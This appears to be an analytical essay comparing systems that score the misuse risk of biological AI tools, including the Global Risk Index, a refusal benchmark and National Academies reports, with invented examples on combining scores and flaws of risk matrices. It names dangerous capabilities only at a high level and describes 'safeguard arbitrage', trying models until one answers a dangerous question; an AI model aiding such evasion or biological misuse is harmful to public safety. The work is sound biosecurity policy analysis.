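Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 volunteers to test the models from a single summer. Biologists have released more than a thousand AI tools, and nobody can run such a trial for each one. Institutes that want to compare tools therefore score features that experts can judge without a laboratory, such as what a tool can design and whether anyone can download it. How closely a score relates to risk depends on which features it includes.

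### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. According to Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), a RAND Europe presentation, the team worked in six steps. It first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design, prediction of pathogens' properties and automation of experiments. It then searched for tools in each category, picked 57 of the most advanced for closer study, and mapped the field, noting when and where developers had released their tools. In the last two steps, it scored the 57 tools and combined each tool's scores into one result.

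Zakaria puts the original list at 1,131 tools and Chan and colleagues put it at 1,107, both from 76 countries. Neither explains the difference, but it hardly affects the scores, since both agree on the 57.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scores each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. Some developers let only selected researchers use their tools, while others publish everything anyone would need to run a copy. The index combines these measures into a composite score that places each tool in one of three groups. It reports the number of red and amber tools, and the size of the third group can be found by subtraction.

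| Group | Tools | Share of the 57 | Zakaria's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Recommended action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

Zakaria's labels describe what someone should do about a tool, not how much harm to expect from it. This fits one of the index's stated aims, to help choose tools for deeper assessment. Similarly, a triage nurse can be right to send one patient straight to a doctor and ask another to wait without having estimated either patient's chance of dying.

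Other publications describe the red group in stronger terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, reports that 23% of the best-performing tools had "high misuse potential". Chan and colleagues refer to tools "classified as potentially dangerous", and RAND's own page uses "high concern". These phrases all appear to refer to the same 13 tools. Someone who read only these descriptions would probably not guess that the classification began as advice about which tools to examine first.

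Outsiders can't check the classification tool by tool, because the index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research competition, take this to be a deliberate precaution. The precaution is sensible, since a public list of the most worrying tools, with notes on which are free, would be of some use to an attacker. But it meant that when Manlangit and colleagues wanted to find out which laws apply to the protein-engineering tools in the index, they had to assemble a substitute list from a public database. They acknowledge that their list leaves out several influential protein models.

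The index also reportedly ranks countries by their contribution, with the United States first and the United Kingdom third. Governments can use this ranking to see where they might reach developers. It is less useful for predicting where misuse is likely, because people in other countries can download a tool the same day an American laboratory publishes it.

### What the colors cover

A risk estimate needs more information than the index provides. Righetti's model of an epidemic, for example, uses six numbers. A tool's availability affects how many people could make an attempt, and its capability and maturity affect how many of them would succeed in the laboratory. But the index has no score for how many people want to cause an epidemic or how many of those the police would stop. A free and reliable tool that no violent group has heard of would get the same color as an identical tool that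 an extremist forum recommends to its members.

The choice of capabilities seems to reflect a judgment about severity. RAND explains that several red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Experts worry about that function mainly because pandemics kill so many people, so calling it misuse-relevant already involves a judgment about severity. However, that judgment concerns only the worst thing someone might do with the function.

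The index also rates tools one at a time, so a color does not measure marginal risk. If four of the 13 red tools do much the same job, withdrawing one would still leave an attacker with three. All four deserve to be red, but each may add almost no risk beyond that of the other three. Cox's problem of the attacker who switches from one building to another applies here to software.

In the index, 61.5% of the red tools (8 of 13) are fully open source, meaning that anyone can obtain and modify them. This often-repeated finding follows partly from the scoring method. Availability counts toward the composite score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable tool that its developers keep private.

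Finding out whether the more dangerous tools are easier or harder to get requires comparing capability with accessibility before combining them. Chan and colleagues report that the index's team also made this comparison and found no correlation. If developers regularly restricted access to their most worrying tools, tools with high capability scores would tend to have low accessibility scores. The lack of this pattern suggests that developers seldom base release decisions on the potential for misuse. It also means that neither score can substitute for the other, so an index has good reason to include both.

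Finding no correlation among these tools doesn't show that none exists. With only 57 tools, a correlation between about −0.26 and 0.26 would fail the usual test of statistical significance, so the study could have missed a modest one. All 57 were among the most advanced of their kind, which narrows the range of capability scores and makes a correlation harder to detect. Accessibility probably didn't vary much either, because 47 of the tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component.

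The index has no separate score for safeguards, apart from restrictions on access. Adding one would probably change few of the colors at present. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards, so a safeguards score would do little to distinguish most tools. Chan and colleagues also argue that once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer enforce user monitoring, access revocation or output screening. A tool's availability thus determines most of what its safeguards could achieve. If developers added protections to the tools they host themselves, an index without a safeguards score would not reflect the improvement.

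### The planned observatory

Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so such a list soon goes out of date. RAND describes existing assessments, apparently including its own, as "mostly static and descriptive". It is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which would assess new tools continuously. RAND still described the observatory as under development in August 2026, and it appears not to have launched by early October.

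According to the plan, software would eventually search the web for new tools, and a specialized language model would do a first screening based on their technical descriptions. Experts would then review the tools that seemed important. RAND intends to publish summaries on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. The observatory would rate tools on capability, accessibility and potential for misuse, so it would cover much the same parts of risk as the index and differ mainly in assessing them more often.

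Having a program read technical descriptions is fast, but it captures only what developers say their tools can do. Peppin and colleagues found specialized tools unreliable outside the tasks they were built for, and a description may not mention this. A description can also understate what a tool can do, for example if the developer writes about vaccines and doesn't mention the tool's other uses. Expert review should catch some of these errors, but only for tools that pass the first screening.

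RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a "calibrated self-assessment of risk" with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate. The question about release may be the useful part, because a developer could see how the result changes if strangers can't download the model. It is less clear that the assessment could be calibrated. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predicted a 30% chance of rain, but there have been no AI-enabled epidemics against which to check a calculator in this way. At best, its results could match the ratings that RAND's experts would have given, which would show that it is consistent with them but not that the ratings are right.

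### Scoring what people could do with a tool

Some systems rate what people might do with AI, regardless of which tool they use. RAND published one in February 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAND system as having two components. The first covers the features of a biological modification that would make it more dangerous, such as easier transmission, and is a rough guide to severity. The second covers the actor's capacity, whereas the Global Risk Index considers people only in terms of how easily they can get a tool.

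A program may be free to download and still be useless to anyone without years of training, so a score for required skill captures something that a score for ease of access misses. But an assessor should say whether the skill score assumes that the actor has an AI agent to operate the tool. Zakaria makes a similar point in the slogan "technical complexity ≠ safety".

Required skill may also be a poor substitute for likelihood. If a modification requires less skill, more people can make it and somebody is more likely to do so, but the likelihood may be far from proportional to the number of people. In Righetti's baseline, people without a PhD in laboratory biology outnumber those with one by more than a thousand to one but account for only about 30% of the yearly probability of an epidemic, because he thinks they are less likely both to try and to succeed. By his numbers, scoring danger in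 proportion to the number of people would overstate the danger from the larger group, relative to the smaller one, by a factor of more than two thousand.

Chan and colleagues propose a simpler scheme with four tiers, from low to high. They assign ten types of capability to the tiers according to how useful each is for misuse, how accessible it is, and how serious the consequences could be. Four types rank as high, including automated laboratory work by AI agents and redesigning proteins to get past DNA suppliers' screening. General protein design ranks as moderate, and data analysis as low. Chan and colleagues call the tiers a heuristic for coordinating policy, not a validated quantitative score.

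That disclaimer is warranted, because the resulting tiers show little sign of accessibility. Individual tools can be open or closed, so a type of capability such as protein design, which includes free, expensive and secret programs, has no single level of accessibility. Chan and colleagues justify individual tiers mostly by consequences or by whether a capability defeats an existing safeguard, and never by how many people can obtain the tools. The scheme would work better if the tiers excluded accessibility and assessors added it for each tool.

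The lowest tier also contains harms of a different kind. For data analysis, the listed path to misuse is a loss of privacy, such as leaked medical records. For one kind of screening in research, it is a drift away from rules and ethics. These may well be problems, but they are not milder forms of the deliberate epidemic at the top of the scale, so the tiers don't rank a single kind of risk.

The scheme's best idea is that a tier depends on context. Chan and colleagues say that protein design should move up from moderate when the user can also order synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or has a system that runs experiments autonomously. This resembles Kaplan and Garrick's insistence on scenarios, since it rates a capability for a particular user in particular circumstances. Mentioning insiders also adds a little information about the threat. But the scheme has no rule for how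 far each circumstance should move a tier, so two assessors could both follow it faithfully and still assign different tiers.

The treatment of proteins shows why results from different systems are hard to compare. Manlangit and colleagues say that protein engineering has more items requiring immediate action than any other category in the Global Risk Index, while Chan and colleagues rate protein design as only moderate. Both results could be sound. The index's figure is a count of tools, so a category with more of the 57 tools will tend to have more that require immediate action, even if its typical tool is no worse than others. Chan and colleagues also rate the alteration of proteins' functions separately from protein design, and place it in the top tier.

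### Putting the worst harms first

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advise people who test these models on what to look for, but do not rate tools themselves. They start from the types of laboratory experiment that US policy on dual-use research singles out for review, such as work that makes a pathogen more transmissible, and match each type to something an AI model might one day do. They call the resulting list of "capabilities of concern" illustrative. Only one of their examples had been fully achieved and validated when they wrote.

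Pannu and colleagues prefer capabilities to the lists of dangerous pathogens that governments have traditionally used. They would keep lists, which make rules easy to follow, for controlling access to the organisms themselves. But a list can't include something that nobody has made yet, and it can give people a false sense of security about everything it omits. The argument is convincing for AI, since a model that designs new things could create a danger that no existing list covers.

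Pannu and colleagues also oppose building tests around threat scenarios, and cite an earlier National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or states would misuse biology. This seems to conflict with Kaplan and Garrick, for whom risk begins with a list of scenarios, partly because the purposes differ. A tester who has a month before a model's release can't imagine every plot, and may do better to check for a few abilities that many plots would require. But Pannu and colleagues still rely on one broad scenario, a pandemic, and leave its details open. They want testers to prioritize capabilities that could lead to pandemics, and nobody can identify those without some idea of how a pandemic might start.

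Testers using this system choose what to examine first by severity alone. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety focuses more on common, less serious accidents. They justify their choice by arguing that testing takes effort and that a transmissible disease can keep spreading, whereas the harm from a poison is self-limiting. This is a reasonable way to allocate limited testing effort, but the resulting order is not a ranking of risks because it leaves out likelihood.

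### Scores that decide access, and scores for refusing

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, combines risk levels, tiers of access, and ways to verify that users are legitimate. Under this framework, developers would require more of people who want to use higher-risk tools.

A rating used to decide who can access a tool has to treat accessibility differently from the Global Risk Index. The index measures risk as it currently stands, so a tool that anyone can download should score higher than the same tool behind an identity check. A developer deciding whether to introduce an identity check needs to know how dangerous the tool would be without one. If current accessibility counted toward the rating, adding a check would lower the tool's score, and the lower score would seem to justify removing the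 check. In the terms laboratories use, a rating used to set access should measure inherent risk, while a rating of tools already in circulation should come closer to residual risk.

Marshall and colleagues measure a safeguard directly. Their benchmark, BioTIER, tests whether general-purpose models refuse dangerous questions about biology and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. They divided the prompts into three sets:

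- 249 on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- 149 on research with both good and bad uses, which models should discuss only with verified scientists.
- 144 on ordinary biology, or on harmless questions about alarming subjects, which models should always answer.

The division into sets includes a judgment about severity, but a model's score is only how often it refuses or answers, which does not measure capability. A weak model that gives wrong answers to every dangerous question scores worse than a highly capable one that refuses them all, although the weak model may be useless to an attacker. Chan and colleagues also mention that, in another benchmark, a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were. Models that work only with genetic or protein sequences can't recognize a user's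 intent or refuse a request, so this kind of test does not apply to most of the tools in the Global Risk Index.

One model's refusals also matter less if another will answer. Marshall and colleagues use the term "safeguard arbitrage" for trying different models until one answers. Suppose that nine of ten equally capable models refuse every dangerous question and the tenth answers them all. The average refusal rate is 90%, but anyone who tries all ten gets every answer. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to adopt a common minimum standard, and they publish a refusal tracker that compares models over time.

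### Why the National Academies did not call their report a risk assessment

The broadest of these systems is also one of the oldest. In 2016 the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies to study how synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, might affect the country's defenses against biological attack. As *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* recounts, the study first devised a framework for assessing potential vulnerabilities and then applied it to the field as it stood. The framework, from 2018, has four factors:

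- *Usability of the technology*: how easy, quick and cheap is it to use, and what stands in the way?
- *Usability as a weapon*: could someone produce and deliver the result, and how many people might it harm?
- *Requirements of actors*: what expertise, money and facilities would an attacker need?
- *Potential for mitigation*: could the authorities prevent an attack, recognize it, trace it and treat the victims?

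This framework covers more of the route from a technology to a harm than the Global Risk Index does. It includes the public health response, which can make the difference between ten deaths and ten thousand in an outbreak, and delivery, which no test of an AI model measures. It does not estimate how many people want to attack. The third factor covers what an attacker would need, which does not depend on how many would-be attackers there are. In terms of the US formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, the framework covers vulnerability and consequence but not threat. The framework is meant for intelligence and public health experts to use alongside biologists, and intelligence agencies are the most likely source of the missing estimate.

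The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) drew on the framework to study biological AI tools. Its committee looked at three problems of increasing difficulty: designing molecules such as toxins, making an existing pathogen more virulent, and designing a virus from scratch. The committee stated that the report was not a formal risk assessment, which would require "a broader assessment beyond technical capability to include intent and other factors". Few documents in this field use the word "risk" so carefully. The committee had the expertise to judge what the tools could do but no particular way to find out who might misuse them, so it assessed the tools' capabilities.

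The report's main measure is "capability uplift". Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), two of whom work at the National Academies, explain in *From capability uplift to capability governance* that the term refers to the ways AI tools in particular increase or change biosecurity risks. The term is easily confused with uplift in Zhang's and Hong's trials, which measured people's performance. The committee did not need volunteers because it compared what biologists can design using AI with what they could design by other methods.

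The committee found that AI tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a virus from scratch and had only limited ability to predict how changes would affect an existing one. In every case, someone still had to make and test the result. The committee concluded that AI biological models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production, but it also said that they reduce the number of designs that need testing. A tool can therefore raise the chance of success for an attacker who has money for only a few attempts, even if every laboratory step remains as hard as before.

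The priorities set by Pannu and colleagues and the committee's findings, both from 2025, would lead testers to examine different tools. The committee found AI most capable with toxins, which don't spread from person to person, and least capable with new viruses, which might spread that way. Pannu and colleagues would have testers start with transmissible diseases, and therefore with abilities that most tools did not yet have. An official who wants to know what people could misuse today should start with the committee's findings, while one who wants early warning of the worst case has reason to use Pannu and colleagues' priorities.

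The committee expected the technology to change and proposed an "if–then" approach, in which observers watch for specific developments and reassess the danger when one occurs. Chan and colleagues report one such development. Researchers have since used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These were close relatives of a known virus, and no published study has shown AI designing a working new pathogen that infects humans. Still, the statement that AI tools could not design a self-replicating virus now needs qualifying. One advantage of statements about capability over color ratings is that an experiment can show they are out of date.

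The table below compares what the systems score. "No" means that a system does not rate that dimension, even if its designers discuss it elsewhere.

| System | What it rates | Capability | Access | Severity | Intent | Likelihood | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | 57 biological AI tools | Yes | Yes | Through the choice of capabilities | No | No | Only limits on access |
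| RAND's risk-scoring tool | Biological modifications and the actors who might make them | Yes, the actor's | No | Through the features of the modification | No | No | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Ten types of capability | Yes | In principle | Yes | Only insiders, as context | No | Suggests controls, and counts evasion of existing ones |
| Pannu and colleagues | Capabilities to test for | Yes | No | Yes, to set priorities | No | No | No |
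| BioTIER | Refusals by general-purpose models | No | No | Through the choice of prompts | No | No | Yes |
| National Academies, 2018 | Uses of synthetic biology | Yes | Yes, through what actors need | Yes | No | No | Yes, as potential for mitigation |
| National Academies, 2025 | Biological AI tools on three design problems | Yes | No | Through the choice of problems | No | No | No |

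## How can the definition of risk change the ranking of tools?

Two assessors can agree on every fact about a set of tools and still disagree about which is the riskiest, because they define risk differently. The three tools below and their numbers are invented. For all three tools, each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting to cause harm in a given year. The added chance of success is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the tool minus the chance that it succeeds without it. Harm is in arbitrary units.

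| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Users | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Added chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Harm from a success | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Tool A might be a specialized program that a company licenses to a few laboratories, and tool B might be a simple program that anyone can use. Tool C produces the most impressive computational results, but few of its users can use them to make anything physical, and most of those who can could do so without the tool.

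To get the added expected harm in a year, an assessor multiplies the number of users by the chance that a user makes an attempt, the added chance of success and the harm from a success:

- Tool A: 100 × 0.00001 × 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100
- Tool B: 100,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 200
- Tool C: 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 50

The order is B, A, C, the reverse of the order by capability. The two orders probably agree more often among real tools, but they don't have to, because the capability score is not one of the four numbers in the calculation.

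A government that could cope with at most 100,000 units of harm from one attack might care only about the chance of exceeding that limit. Tool A adds 1 in 10,000 to that chance each year, and tool C adds 1 in 20,000. Tool B adds nothing, because a successful attack with it causes only 10,000 units.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | C (5) | A (4) | B (2) |
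| Number of users | B (100,000) | C (10,000) | A (100) |
| Added expected harm a year | B (200) | A (100) | C (50) |
| Added yearly chance of harm above 100,000 units | A (0.01%) | C (0.005%) | B (0%) |

Each tool comes first by at least one measure and last by at least one other.

Tool B's place in the last row also depends on assuming that every success causes 10,000 units of harm, when that figure might only be an average. Suppose that 99 in 100 successes with tool B cause negligible harm and the remaining one causes 1,000,000 units. The average is still 10,000 and the added expected harm is still 200. But the chance of harm above 100,000 units is now 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. That is twice the figure for tool A, so tool B moves from last place to first.

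### When uncertainty erases the ranking

Tool B's lead on expected harm depends on the estimate that it adds about 0.02 to the chance of success. Suppose the best available trial gives a range of 0.005 to 0.05 instead. Tool B's added expected harm is then between 50 and 500. It ties with tool C at 0.005, ties with tool A at 0.01, and is five times as harmful as tool A at 0.05. Uncertainty in this one input is enough to prevent the assessor from saying which tool ranks first. A tenfold range is not unusually wide. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the main result was consistent with AI having either helped or hindered the novices.

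Other uncertainties do not change the ranking, because they cancel out of the ratio between two tools, as they did between Righetti's two estimates. If the chance that a user attempts harm could be between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the added expected harm is between 10 and 1,000 for tool A and between 20 and 2,000 for tool B. The ranges overlap, but for any given chance, tool B's figure is twice tool A's.

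The rate of attempted harm cancels only if it is the same for the users of every tool. If the company behind tool A checks its customers' backgrounds, and this cuts their chance of attempting harm to 1 in a million, the figure for tool A falls from 100 to 10 and it drops to last place. Researchers know very little about how many people want to cause harm, and presumably even less about how this differs between the users of different tools.

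### Adding and multiplying scores

Few assessors have numbers like these for real tools. Many instead give each tool several scores, often from 1 to 5, and combine them. Two more invented tools show what can go wrong.

| | Capability | Access | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool D | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Tool E | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Tool D ranks higher if the assessor adds the scores, and tool E ranks higher if the assessor multiplies them.

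Scores of this kind are usually *ordinal*, meaning they rank things without measuring the distances between them. A tool that scores 4 is more capable than one that scores 2, but not necessarily twice as capable. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares such scores to school grades and notes that addition and multiplication are undefined for them, although risk assessors routinely do both. It lists several ways to number the same five levels, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. All of them preserve the order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one to another.

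The choice of numbers can nevertheless change the ranking, even when the tools stay the same. If the assessor numbers the levels from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, tool D scores 7 and 3 and tool E scores 5 and 4. The products are 21 and 20, so tool D now ranks first by multiplication as well. Adding the same amount to every level doesn't affect the ranking by sums, but changing the gaps between levels can. If the second level of access counts as 4 instead of 2 on the original scale, the sum is 7 for tool E and still 6 for tool D, so tool E ranks first.

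Multiplication is safe for quantities with a true zero, such as weights, probabilities and numbers of users, so the calculation for tools A, B and C does not have this problem. Counting the harm in thousands of units would divide all three results by 1,000 and leave their order unchanged.

Adding scores can also be legitimate, if each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The scores are then logarithms, and

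log(x × y) = log x + log y

In the three-tool example, the four inputs for tool A have base-10 logarithms of 2, −5, −1 and 6. They add up to 2, which is the logarithm of 100, the correct answer. If each point for capability and access meant a tenfold increase, adding the scores would be the right way to compare tools D and E, and tool D would be ten times as dangerous as tool E. If the scores were proportional to the quantities, multiplying them would be right, and tool E would be slightly more dangerous. Engineers use both methods. According to Krisper, a standard procedure in the car industry adds roughly logarithmic ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, while a widely used method for studying how products fail multiplies its ratings. A panel of biologists who score a tool's capability from 1 to 5 have probably not decided whether their scores are logarithmic or proportional.

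### What a sum or a product assumes

Economists have had the same problem with indexes that rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the assumptions behind each way of combining scores.

When scores are added, a high score on one dimension can always make up for a low score on another, at a fixed rate set by the weights. People usually choose weights to express how important each dimension is, but the OECD points out that in a sum they work as rates of exchange. If capability has twice the weight of access, one point of capability offsets two points of access, whether or not anyone would accept that trade. Leaving the weights out has the same problem because it makes them equal.

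Adding scores also assumes that the dimensions neither reinforce nor obstruct one another. The OECD gives the example of four air pollutants that together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Capability and access also interact. A tool that nobody outside its developer's building can run might score 5 for capability and 0 for access. Adding these scores gives 5, the same total as for a tool that scores 2 for capability and 3 for access. Multiplying them gives 0, which is correct for outsiders because the tool can't help them do harm.

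When scores are multiplied, or combined with the closely related geometric mean, a high score on one dimension offsets low scores on the others less than it does in a sum. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four dimensions with another that scores 6 on all four. Their sums are equal, but their geometric means are about 2.14 and 6, so the lopsided country does much worse. High scores are good on those scales but bad for AI tools, so multiplying makes a lopsided tool look safer. This makes sense if the dimensions are steps that must all succeed, because one nearly impossible step makes the whole attack unlikely to succeed. If they are separate routes to harm, an assessor would do better to add the scores or report the highest, because a tool that is excellent for one kind of attack is not safe even if it is useless for three others.

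The method used to combine scores can change rankings of real data. The OECD ranked 23 countries by technological achievement using several methods, with the same eight indicators and equal weights each time. South Korea ranked fifth by addition, sixteenth by the geometric mean, and ninth by a method that compares countries in pairs and does not let strengths compensate for weaknesses.

The right way of combining scores can't make up for leaving out a dimension. Suppose an assessor scores tools A, B and C only on capability and access, and the access score is the number of zeros in the user count.

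| | Capability | Access | Sum | Product | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 50 |
| Tool B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 200 |
| Tool A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 100 |

Tool C ranks first by both methods, even though it adds the least expected harm. Neither score reflects how little it improves anyone's chance of success.

A composite index can also count the same thing twice. If more mature tools also tend to be more capable, an index that scores maturity and capability separately gives extra weight to whatever the two have in common. But the OECD warns against dropping an indicator just because it correlates with another, since the two may still measure different things.

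Its remedy for these arbitrary choices is to repeat the ranking many times with different weights, scales and methods, and to report the range of places each country occupies. An index of AI tools could do the same, and a tool that stayed in the top five throughout would deserve attention. But this works only for different ways of measuring the same thing. Averaging tool A's places over the four measures in the earlier table would be pointless, because each one measures something different. The OECD likewise insists that a robust ranking isn't enough without a sound idea of what the index should measure.

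Simple linear scoring can still beat intuition when people check its predictions against reality, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late. Nobody can yet check scores for biological AI tools this way, because there is no record of attacks to compare them with, and the same is true of RAND's planned calculator.

### Cox on risk matrices

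A risk matrix, such as Staffordshire's, is a grid of likelihood and severity. The assessor gives each cell a color or a rating before placing any risks in the grid. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can sometimes give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

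In one of his examples, which Krisper retells, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the larger spill would rate as more severe and so as the higher risk. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger one.

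Risk matrices give the worst results when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the case Cox used to prove this. The matrix has four cells. A risk rates as low if it is low on both scales, high if it is high on both, and medium otherwise. Frequency and severity always add up to the same total. In the table below, both scales run from 0 to 1, the total is 0.75, and anything above 0.5 is high.

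| Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 (low) | 0.375 (low) | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.15 (low) | 0.60 (high) | 0.09 | Medium |

The risk rated low is the largest of the three. With these numbers, every risk rated medium has a product below 0.125, and every risk rated low has a product of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. If frequency and severity rose together instead, most risks would fall in the low-low and high-high cells, which the matrix puts in the right order.

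Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996 for 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although its lowest category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It misranked risks only when they added points generated from a curve fitted to the real data. The matrix rated two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

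This is only mildly reassuring. Vatanpour and colleagues assigned the severities themselves, in powers of ten, and used them both to place the infections in the matrix and to calculate the risks they compared with it, which made agreement more likely. Their matrix also had many more cells than Cox's, and a finer grid makes errors smaller, though it can't remove them. Matrices used in practice usually have four or five rows and columns.

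AI tools quite likely follow the dangerous pattern, in which more frequent harms are milder. Carrying out a small poisoning takes less skill than starting an epidemic, so more people could manage it. The Global Risk Index found that capability and accessibility are uncorrelated, but this doesn't settle the matter, because neither measures frequency or severity. The three-tool example follows the pattern, since tool B causes the most frequent successes and the mildest harm. If an assessor put tools A, B and C in a four-cell matrix, and counted more than 1% a year as a high frequency and more than 100,000 units as a high severity, all three would rate as medium despite a fourfold difference in expected harm.

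Cox also argued that the categories can't show where to spend money. Even correct risk figures aren't enough to decide this. Suppose an identity check would prevent half of the harm from tool A but a tenth of the harm from tool B, at the same cost. It would prevent 50 units of harm a year if applied to tool A and 20 if applied to tool B, although tool B poses the greater risk.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

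A ranking can also go wrong when the figures for different tools measure slightly different things. The mismatch is easy to overlook because it may be mentioned in a footnote. Each row below changes one thing about the original example.

| What must match | What happens if it changes | Added expected harm, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Nothing changes | B 200, A 100, C 50 |
| Harm | The units are people harmed, and the assessor now counts only deaths. One in 100 of those harmed with tool B dies, and everyone harmed with tools A and C. | A 100, C 50, B 2 |
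| Actor | The 0.10 for tool A came from experts. The people who attempt harm are novices, for whom the tool adds 0.001. | B 200, C 50, A 1 |
| Baseline | The assessor compares tool C with a world without similar tools, where it would add 0.05. | C 5,000, B 200, A 100 |
| Period | The 200 for tool B turns out to cover five years, not one. | A 100, C 50, B 40 |
| Safeguards | All three tools become available to 100,000 people. | A 100,000, C 500, B 200 |

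The last row shows that tool A looked fairly harmless at first because only 100 people could use it. The original figure was therefore closer to its residual risk than to its inherent risk. Either can be the right measure to rank by, but comparing one tool's residual risk with another's inherent risk isn't useful. The row's figure also depends on the assumption that the new users are as skilled as the old ones. If opening tool A to everyone cut its added chance of success from 0.10 to 0.001, its added expected harm would be 1,000, still the highest of the three.

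Using the same baseline is probably the condition that assessors most often break without noticing. Some trials compare a model with the internet, while others, like Reflection AI's, compare it with another model. A table that combines both kinds of result will reflect differences between the baselines as much as differences between the tools.

When the inputs are scores, the raters must also agree with one another. According to Cox, different users of a matrix may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the ISO standard on risk assessment techniques, which states that there tends to be "significant variation between raters". Even careful raters can disagree. In the car industry's scale for exposure, as Krisper describes it, one level means "a few times per year" and the next means "once a month or more often". Something that happens six times a year falls between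 them, so two engineers could choose different levels. Scales for AI tools have similar gaps. One biologist might take "needs some expertise" to mean a weekend course, while another might take it to mean a doctorate.

An index can check this by having two people score the same tools separately, but a simple percentage of agreement is misleading. Suppose that each rater calls 80% of tools "high" and the rest "low", completely at random. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the tools without having looked at any of them. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

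κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters actually agree on 75% of the tools, kappa is 0.07 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.22. This is closer to 0 (guessing) than to 1 (perfect agreement). Even high agreement would show only that the raters read the scale in the same way, and both could still be wrong about the tools.

If raters differ mainly in strictness, it helps to have the same people score every tool. A rater who scores everything one point too high has little effect on a ranking by sums, as long as nobody else's scores are mixed in. But adding the same number to every score can reverse a ranking by products, as it did for tools D and E.

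### Tools used together, and tools that replace one another

Even after a fair comparison, the scores of separate tools can't simply be added to find their combined danger. The ISO standard rejects adding ratings from a risk matrix, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Expected harms can be added, but the total of 350 units a year for tools A, B and C assumes that no tool changes the effect of another.

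Suppose that the 100 users of tool A are also among the 10,000 users of tool C, that they are skilled enough to operate tool C properly, and that using both tools raises a person's chance of success by 0.30. The added expected harm from these 100 people is then 0.001 attempts × 0.30 × 1,000,000, or 300. The other 9,900 users of tool C add 49.5. Together, the two tools therefore add 349.5 units a year, compared with the 150 obtained by adding their separate figures.

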